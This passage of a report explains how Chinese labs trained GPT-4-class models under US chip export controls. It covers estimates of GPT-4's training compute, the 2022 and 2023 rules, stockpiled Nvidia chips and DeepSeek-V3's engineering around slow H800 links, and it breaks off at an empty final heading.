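# How Chinese AI labs reached GPT-4-class models: stockpiled Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend and the limits of SMIC

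## What counts as GPT-4-class, and what the chip rules restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have nevertheless matched and then well surpassed GPT-4, the large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of a text) that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. They used Nvidia chips bought before each rule took effect, versions that Nvidia altered to comply with the rules, chips smuggled in or rented abroad, and Ascend accelerators from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures silicon for the Ascend line, so its capacity partly determines how many AI chips China can produce for itself.

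### GPT-4 as a yardstick

A GPT-4-class model matches the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on general benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The most familiar is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. People also use the label loosely for models that took about as much computation to train as GPT-4. A model can match GPT-4 on benchmarks with far less training computation, which matters for judging export controls.

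Scale here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. For most language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

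OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The usual estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, from *Compute-intensive models*, a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that it could be off by somewhat more than a factor of two. Epoch also gives the entry its lowest confidence label, "Speculative", which Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* defines as allowing an error of up to 30 times in either direction. The interval is probably the better guide for this model.

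The number of chips is less certain than the total compute. *100,000 H100 Clusters*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives almost the same total (2.15 × 10^25 FLOP) but puts the number of A100s at about 20,000, running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 20,000 of them running at that rate for 95 days would perform about 5.1 × 10^25. Reaching 2.15 × 10^25 takes 42% of that peak, a share known as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. With 25,000 chips over the same period, the share drops to about 33%. It is hard to choose between the two chip counts because both shares are plausible (Nvidia reported 41 to 42% for a large training run of its own in 2024). The agreement on total compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's entry for GPT-4 relies on SemiAnalysis for the size of the training data,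 which OpenAI has not confirmed.

*GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) describes GPT-4 as a model with more than a trillion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. A common form of this design is called a mixture of experts. If the unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion training tokens is right, the compute estimate implies that GPT-4 uses around 270 billion parameters for each token.

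### When Chinese models reached that level

The first Chinese model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was probably GLM-4, which the Beijing company Zhipu AI released in January 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but this estimate is less certain than it looks. Zhipu disclosed the ten trillion training tokens but not the number of parameters, so Epoch used someone else's unsourced guess of 200 billion. With fewer than about 167 billion parameters, the model would miss the threshold. The previous generation had 130 billion, and Zhipu's paper implies that GLM-4 was larger. Epoch's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP marks the estimate "High-precision", which seems too generous given the guessed parameter count.

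That 2025 list includes three other Chinese models. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, from October 2024, is estimated at 2.5 × 10^25, again with a speculative parameter count. Epoch inferred its estimate for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus from test scores alone. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25, is the only one of the four for which Epoch notes that the developers compared their compute with that of other models.

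When a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 on benchmarks depends on whose measurements are used. Zhipu's paper on the GLM-4 family described it as close to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's improved version of November 2023, but developers choose which results to publish. Epoch's compute estimates provide a better check, although they weren't made for this purpose. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates how much compute a model would normally have needed to reach its scores on several benchmarks. This method gave 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, released in August 2024, compared with 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024.

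These compute estimates are rough, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew. But they rank models by test scores reasonably well, and they place GLM-4-Plus above GPT-4 Turbo. Some of those scores come from developers, so the ranking is not fully independent. Chinese models probably reached GPT-4's level between January and August 2024, ten to seventeen months after GPT-4's release. By early 2025 there was little doubt that they had. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the models of the Chinese lab DeepSeek broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

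### Why a match can cost less compute than the original

CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that better algorithms and model designs cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If that estimate is right, a result that needed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start would need 7 × 10^24 a year later and about 2.3 × 10^24 after two years. Sources of the saving include better training data and sparse designs, which need less compute because they use only some of the model's parameters for each token.

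In Epoch's trials of its scoring method, DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, had the benchmark scores of a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 and scored like a model trained with nearly twice that. Individual results are noisy, and the method erred the other way for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but they are consistent with Chinese developers getting a lot out of each operation. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-known example of this efficiency.

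American companies benefit from the same trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI trained the later and better model with less compute than its predecessor. It also cautions that "training compute" covers only the final run, which applies to every figure above. The experiments leading up to that run can use more compute, and a chip shortage limits them too.

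In hardware terms, matching GPT-4 in 2024 was a lesser achievement than building it in 2022 and 2023. By late 2026, GPT-4 is an old standard. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. GPT-4 is still a useful reference point because it came out just after the first chip rule, so it is a fair test of what that rule prevented.

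### Chips, memory and H100-equivalents

A die is a single piece of processed silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished chip that a customer installs. It may hold several dies, and in most AI chips it also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die that does the arithmetic. Two dies in one package therefore count as one chip, and a factory with plenty of good dies can still ship few chips if it lacks HBM.

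Training sets a model's parameters, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange partial results, so a slow interconnect (the links between chips) can slow the whole system. Inference depends more on how fast chips can read memory, because producing each token requires reading every parameter the model uses. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all of them, at two bytes each, that means reading 2 terabytes per token, or about 67 terabytes per second at a fast reader's pace of 33 tokens per second. Patel and Wong calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not reach that speed, and that most of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle. Sparse models reduce the problem by reading fewer parameters per token.

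Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, the A100's successor. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post that tried to forecast GPT-4 from public hardware data, lists the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Epoch's database lists the H100's as 989. An A100 is therefore 312 / 989, or about 0.32 of an H100, and GPT-4's 20,000 to 25,000 A100s equal about 6,300 to 7,900 H100-equivalents.

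The H100-equivalent is a crude unit. It leaves out memory, links between chips and software, so two chips with the same peak speed can differ a lot in how much useful work they do. Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower links, and it still counts as one full H100-equivalent.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first rule came from the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the Bureau released on October 7, an exporter needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions together:

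- its links to other chips, leaving out memory, could carry 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions;
- its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The Bureau would review most license applications with a presumption of denial, so the license requirement was in practice a ban. The requirement also applied to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it could cover Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. A separate part of the rule restricted chipmaking equipment.

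The A100 was just over both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. But a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia only needed to get under one of them. Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Industry sources told CSIS that the company made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links but not their arithmetic. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, took some minor redesign.

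According to CSIS's government sources, American officials thought Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design any new product for China. Former officials said it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that the rule would not have its intended effect. The government did not correct it until October 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with an effective date of November 17, dropped the condition on links. It also gave the measure of arithmetic a tidier definition, total processing performance (TPP):

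TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the speed on the chip's data sheet. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest result.

The Bureau then added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters (counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors). *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's client alert, describes the limit as a guard against workarounds such as combining many small chips. Dividing a powerful die into four brings each piece under a TPP limit but doesn't change its performance density.

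The 2023 rule sets two levels of control for data-center chips. The stricter level covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower level covers other chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips can notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection.

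The table shows how both rules apply to Nvidia's chips. The link speeds and the H20's 148 teraFLOP/s are the commonly quoted specifications. TPP here is the 16-bit speed times 16.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | TPP | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 600 | Over both limits | Over 4,800 |
| A800 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the link limit | Over 4,800 |
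| H100 | 1.00 | 15,824 | 900 | Over both limits | Over 4,800 |
| H800 | 1.00 | 15,824 | 400 | Under the link limit | Over 4,800 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the processing limit | Under 2,400, with density under 3.2 |

Removing the link condition was enough by itself to stop the A800 and H800, because both chips have a TPP above the rule's 4,800 threshold. Officials credited the density limit with stopping them, as Export Compliance Daily reported at the time.

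The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, was subject to neither level of control. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, which keeps it out of one part of the notification band. Its die is about 814 square millimeters, giving it a density of roughly 2.9, which keeps it out of the other part. The H20 has about 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, but its links are as fast because the 2023 rule no longer counted link speed.

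The Bureau also extended the license requirement to many other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China, though it would normally approve sales to customers there. For companies headquartered in China, the requirement now applied anywhere in the world, without the same leniency. The Bureau said it was concerned that these companies would otherwise set up data centers abroad and train their models there.

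## Chips bought before the bans: High-Flyer, 01.AI and the large platforms

The best-known Chinese stock of pre-ban chips belonged to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. Liang Wenfeng cofounded it in 2015 and also runs DeepSeek, the AI lab it set up in 2023. By mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centers. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many A100s.

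### High-Flyer's A100s

Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek* traces the spending through the fund's website and social media posts. The first cluster had 1,100 chips, cost 200 million yuan and began work in 2020. The second had about 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan and was complete a year later. Baptista says both clusters used A100s, but this is probably wrong for the first, because Nvidia only released the A100 in 2020 and Liang has dated his first thousand chips to 2019. The correction would hardly change the A100 total, since nearly all of those chips were in the second cluster.

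*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the second cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. High-Flyer bought the A100 as a plug-in card for ordinary servers instead of buying Nvidia's own server, the DGX, in which fast links join all eight chips. Its servers cost 60% as much as a DGX and reached 83% of the speed at multiplying matrices, the main operation in training. It saved even more on the network, because each server had one network card instead of the DGX's nine, and the cluster used 122 switches instead of the 1,320 a DGX cluster would need. The whole cluster cost about half as much as a DGX cluster of the same size.

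The drawback was slow communication. Nvidia's standard software added up the chips' partial results across High-Flyer's servers at 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second. Its engineers wrote a replacement that moves the data to each server's main processor and adds it up there, which raised the speed to between 6.3 and 8.1. This experience with slow links helped again when DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

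Liang told the journalist 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that the trading firm wanted 10,000 of these chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He said that purely quantitative investing would need only a few cards, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress in AI would take a lot of compute. He compared the purchase to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it.

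Liang was recruiting for DeepSeek at the time, and his account may make the purchase look more farsighted than it was. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* says the fund built its clusters for a plainer reason, to analyze financial data. The hardware is also consistent with a modest purpose. An and colleagues explain that the cheaper cards were good enough in 2021 because many popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. The engineers added fast links between pairs of chips only when large language models needed them. Neither WIRED nor An and colleagues describe High-Flyer as preparing for an embargo, and it finished the cluster before the United States restricted the A100.

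Running at 30% of their peak speed, 10,000 A100s could in theory match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about 260 days, though this would have been harder in practice. The largest language-model test that An and colleagues report used 640 chips, and at that size the speed-up was already about a quarter below the ideal. Fire-Flyer 2 could still easily handle smaller models, and it later trained models for DeepSeek.

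### Why no lawful stockpile held H100s

Sales of the A100 to China ended before the October 2022 rule. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 or the "forthcoming H100" to China, according to an Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Converge Digest reported that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a similar two-part test in October.

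Chinese labs' lawful stockpiles held A100s bought before late August 2022, and A800s and H800s bought before October 2023. H100s are often wrongly included, but the chip was still "forthcoming" when the license requirement took effect, so Chinese buyers could never import it freely. CSIS says it "has never been legally available in China". Any H100s in a Chinese data center were smuggled unless the Bureau had granted a license, which it would normally have refused. Labs could also use H100s in data centers abroad.

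### 01.AI and the Yi models

The best-known claim to the contrary came from Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive who started the Beijing company 01.AI in 2023. That November he told Bloomberg that 01.AI had enough Nvidia chips for 18 months. The company had begun buying them earlier that year, partly with money borrowed from Lee's venture capital firm. Toh's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* quotes Lee as explaining that "we felt we had to". Lee didn't say how many chips 01.AI had. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* points out that "18 months" is an unclear measure, since larger models need more chips to train and run. Lee may have meant that the stock would cover the company's own plans for that period.

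In May 2024 Lee said that 01.AI had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China". *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Rai, 2024) reports that Alibaba, an investor in the company, supplied some of the H100s, and that 01.AI also used H800s. Lee's claim is hard to reconcile with the license requirement, which was already in force when he founded the company. Perhaps he was using "H100" to include the H800, although Rai distinguishes between the two chips.

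The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on 01.AI's flagship model of that October, names only Nvidia's "Hopper" generation of chips, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. It reports that one routine ran at 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second on each chip. That rules out the H20 for this routine, because its 8-bit peak is about 296 trillion, but the figure fits both the H100 and the H800, which have the same arithmetic speed.

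The evidence on the model's quality is much better, and even its weaker results put Yi-Lightning in the GPT-4 class. Yi-Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model, entered Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, in sixth place on October 16, 2024. It scored 1287, effectively a tie with the 1285 of OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the standard tests in the report, it was level with GPT-4o in mathematics (76.4 against 76.0) but behind in programming (83.5 against 90.5) and in following instructions (81.9 against 87.6). The company attributes the gap to having worked more on what users prefer than on benchmark scores.

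Lee said that 01.AI had trained the model on 2,000 chips for $3 million, compared with $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* objected that 2,000 H100s at about $30,000 each would cost $6 million. They would actually cost $60 million, but Lee probably meant the cost of using the chips for one training run, and in that case their purchase price doesn't contradict his figure. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate that CSIS quotes for DeepSeek's training, $3 million pays for 1.5 million chip-hours, or 31 days on 2,000 chips. In that time, 2,000 H800s running at 40% of peak would perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of GPT-4's estimated total.

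This is close to what Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress would predict for a model trained two years after GPT-4, so Lee's figure is plausible for the final run. But he is the only source for it, since the technical report gives no cost, chip count, parameter count or number of training tokens. Earlier experiments would add to the cost.

In December 2024, 01.AI reportedly disbanded the teams that trained its models from scratch. The source, systems-analysis.ru's *Yi (01.AI)*, is weak because it is a reference page that cites unnamed media reports. If the report is right, 01.AI gave up that work before its chips were due to run out, since Lee had described an 18-month reserve 13 months earlier.

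### The platforms' orders of 2023

China's largest internet companies ordered far more chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported, according to Reuters (2023), that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year for $1 billion, or roughly $10,000 each. They had also ordered $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November that the company had been the first to order the more powerful H800 and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China.

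By late October 2023, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had placed orders with Nvidia for 2024 worth more than $5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia probably never delivered most of these orders. The October 2023 rule was supposed to take effect after 30 days, and Nvidia planned to rush out some deliveries before then. But the US government told the company that the rule applied to its chips immediately, as Nvidia disclosed on October 24.

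Nvidia had not prioritized making A800s and H800s in 2023 and planned to sell more of them in 2024, according to the Journal article reposted in World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. At $30,000 per chip, the $5 billion of orders would buy about 167,000 H800s, more than China is thought to have bought in the year they were on sale. Although the 2023 rule came late, it still blocked a large share of the chips Chinese companies wanted.

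### How much computing power the purchases add up to

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most complete public count, based on Epoch AI's sales estimates. The last column below converts that count into GPT-4-sized training runs (an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP each), assuming every chip is used for training all year at 40% utilization.

| Chip | Estimated number bought legally | H100-equivalents | GPT-4-sized runs per year |
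|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 37 |
| A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 23 |
| H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 69 |
| Total | 435,289 | 216,961 | 129 |

An H100-equivalent has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so 216,961 of them running at 40% of peak perform 8.6 × 10^19 operations per second. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, that comes to 2.7 × 10^27 operations, or 129 times the total used to train GPT-4. At 30% utilization, which might be more realistic for the A800 and H800 with their slower links, the multiple is about 97. The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute has a larger effect, with Epoch AI's confidence interval giving a multiple from about 60 to 330.

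The chip counts are far less exact than they look. ChinaTalk is least confident in the A100 figure, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and the Chinese share is hard to separate. The A800 and H800 were mainly for China, so they are easier to count. Their numbers are also roughly consistent with Nvidia's revenue. At $10,000 per A800 and $30,000 per H800, they would have cost about $4.7 billion. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China, which include other kinds of chips, at more than $9 billion for the year to October 2023.

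Even if the true total were half as large, it would have been ample for training GPT-4-class models. The harder part was getting enough chips into one place. GPT-4 took 20,000 to 25,000 A100s working together, while in mid-2022 roughly 10,000 were enough to put High-Flyer among the top five owners in China. Most of the chips counted here were also used for other work, such as running finished models for users and testing ideas for the next ones. A tenth of the total capacity would still be enough for about 13 final training runs of GPT-4's size each year.

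### What a stockpile can and cannot do

A stockpile is most useful for reaching a fixed target, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach it. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the same chips can train nine times as many GPT-4-class models after two years. This is a large part of why chips bought in 2021 and 2023 were enough to match GPT-4 in 2024.

It is much less useful for keeping up with the leading American developers, who benefit from the same algorithms and can keep buying chips. CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that the computing resources behind AI models have grown 4.6-fold a year. If training runs grew at this pace from GPT-4 in March 2023, by about mid-2026 a single run would need all 435,000 chips for a year. xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025 roughly followed this trend, though not every new model has. All the chips in the table would need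 about two months to match Grok-3's estimated training compute, and no Chinese company owned more than a fraction of them.

The chips also wear out, and ChinaTalk's count of chips sold doesn't subtract those that have since burned out. At Fire-Flyer 2, An and colleagues recorded memory errors, failed network connections and frequent faults in the links added between pairs of chips. A reset clears many of these errors, but one class of fault usually requires returning the card to the manufacturer, and a replacement A100 would now need a US export license. Age itself seems to be less of a problem. Liang told his interviewer that old Nvidia cards held their value well and that many people still used cards from years earlier.

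Companies with a fixed stock of chips had to ration them. Lau said that Tencent's H800s would last for at least "a couple of generations" of its Hunyuan model, but that the company would try to keep most of its powerful chips for training. He was also concerned about having fewer to offer cloud customers, and Tencent had started looking for Chinese suppliers. According to DigiTimes, 01.AI was exploring Chinese chips by January 2024, when it still had most of its 18-month supply, although this meant rewriting its software. DeepSeek had High-Flyer's A100s and a supply of H800s, but Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

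## DeepSeek-V3: a GPT-4-class model trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after training it on H800s, whose links are slower than the H100's. It described the run in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in a paper on the hardware by Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). That makes V3 the best case for working out how much the H800's slower links held back a Chinese lab.

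### The training run in numbers

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, though that estimate is uncertain enough that the fraction could be anywhere from a thirteenth to two fifths. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

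If the unconfirmed description of GPT-4 is right, the whole gap comes from the number of parameters used for each token. GPT-4 would use around 270 billion, seven times as many as V3, and would have trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Pre-training, the main stage in which V3 learned from those tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the text V3 can handle at once to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 chip-hours, and turning it into a chat assistant took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster.

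The chip-hours also let us estimate how much of the chips' capacity DeepSeek used. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. The fuller count of operations gives 386 trillion, or 39%, almost exactly the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured on the cluster. They also report 43.7% utilization, using a convention that counts some attention operations a program can skip.

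These are ordinary values for a large training run, so 2,048 H800s could have done this work in the time DeepSeek reported. A result of 80% would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding some of its chips. But the calculation only checks whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, because every input comes from DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* arrives at the same chip-hours, but from the same published figures.

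The percentages also slightly overstate how efficiently the run used its chips. V3 did most of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the H800's peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was only about 20%.

### How V3 compares with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran the tests itself.

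| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
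| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | 85.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |

V3 was far ahead of the two American models in mathematics, clearly behind in English factual knowledge, and roughly level on the other tests. DeepSeek attributes the weaker English factual knowledge to devoting more of the training data to Chinese.

Arena-Hard is the most direct comparison with the original GPT-4, from March 2023. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, V3's answers beat GPT-4's about 85% of the time. An AI judge can favor style over substance, so the exact rate doesn't mean much. But together with the other scores, it leaves little doubt that V3 was well above GPT-4's level.

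### What the H800 lacks

DeepSeek's servers each hold eight H800s. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and servers exchange data over InfiniBand, a slower network. On the H800, Nvidia slowed NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, counting both directions. It also cut the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for language models.

NVLink on the H800 can carry 200 gigabytes per second in one direction, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. Each network card carries 50, of which they could use about 40. DeepSeek gave every chip its own card, or eight per server, whereas High-Flyer's older A100 cluster had one per server.

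The reduced NVLink speed mainly hurts tensor parallelism, a common way of training large models. It splits each large multiplication among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results in every layer. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3 and instead divided the model's 61 layers into 16 successive stages on different chips, and spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers.

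Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold larger pieces of the calculation, so DeepSeek had to save memory. It recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and kept others in 8-bit form. It also moved a running average of the parameters to the servers' CPU memory.

### How the design works around slow links

**Sparse experts.** Each of V3's layers after the first three contains 256 small subnetworks, called "experts", plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model picks the eight most suitable experts for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. A model of the same size that used all of them would need 18 times as much arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which is much smaller but uses all its parameters, needs 394 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for V3.

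The mixture-of-experts design is older than the chip rules. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to Google's GShard translation model of 2020 and notes that DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024. The design also makes the communication problem worse, because in almost every layer the chips have to send each token to its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek found that this would take about as long as the computation.

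DeepSeek restricted the choice of experts so that the eight chosen for each token are in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then copies it to the right chips inside. The experts could otherwise be in eight different servers, so the limit cuts the worst-case network traffic in half, from eight crossings per token to four.

DeepSeek matched this scheme to the speeds of its links. NVLink's usable 160 gigabytes per second is 3.2 times the network card's 50, so in the time the network takes to deliver a token to one server, NVLink can pass it to an average of 3.2 experts there. Across four servers, that allows about 13 experts per token. V3 uses only eight, so NVLink had capacity to spare for this part of the work even at its reduced speed.

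**Overlapping communication with computation.** DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds small batches of data into both ends of the 16-stage pipeline at once. While a chip computes on one batch, the data for another is in transit, so most of the communication takes no extra time. The method requires two copies of the parameters and still leaves gaps in the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 2.1 seconds of idle chip time from these gaps in a typical 19.9-second training step.

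An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing. DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, to forward data between the network and NVLink and to add up the results returned by the experts. It programmed them partly in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, so that they would interfere less with the other 112. Losing these units to communication is the design's most visible drawback, and Zhao and colleagues urge chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job.

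DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit numbers for much of its training, while most large models of the time used 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits can double the speed of a multiplication and halves the memory for its inputs. But rounding errors can build up, especially because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds 8-bit products. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, DeepSeek saw errors of nearly 2%.

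It dealt with this by scaling numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value couldn't spoil the precision of the rest, and by moving running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training. The chips also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved that traffic on the links, though the results still came back in 16-bit form.

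DeepSeek-V3 compresses its attention memory, the data a model stores about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute it again while writing an answer. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that means 9 gigabytes instead of 66. The compression makes V3 much cheaper to run but did little to speed up its training.

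The table separates the savings in computation from the ways of coping with slow links.

| Technique | Effect on computation in training | Effect on communication |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | 18 times less than using all parameters | Adds a lot of traffic |
| Four-server limit | None | Up to half the network traffic |
| DualPipe | Fewer idle periods | Hides most of the transfer time |
| 20 units for moving data | Gives up 15% of the chip's units | Keeps the links fully used |
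| 8-bit arithmetic | Same number of operations, up to twice as fast | Halves the data sent to experts |
| Compressed attention memory | Little | Little; mainly saves memory in use |

V3 needed little compute mainly because of its sparse experts, which would have been just as useful on H100s. The four-server limit, DualPipe and the reserved units mostly kept communication from undoing that saving. An H100 cluster with the same network cards would have needed some of these measures too, since the traffic between servers would have been the same.

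### How much the handicap cost

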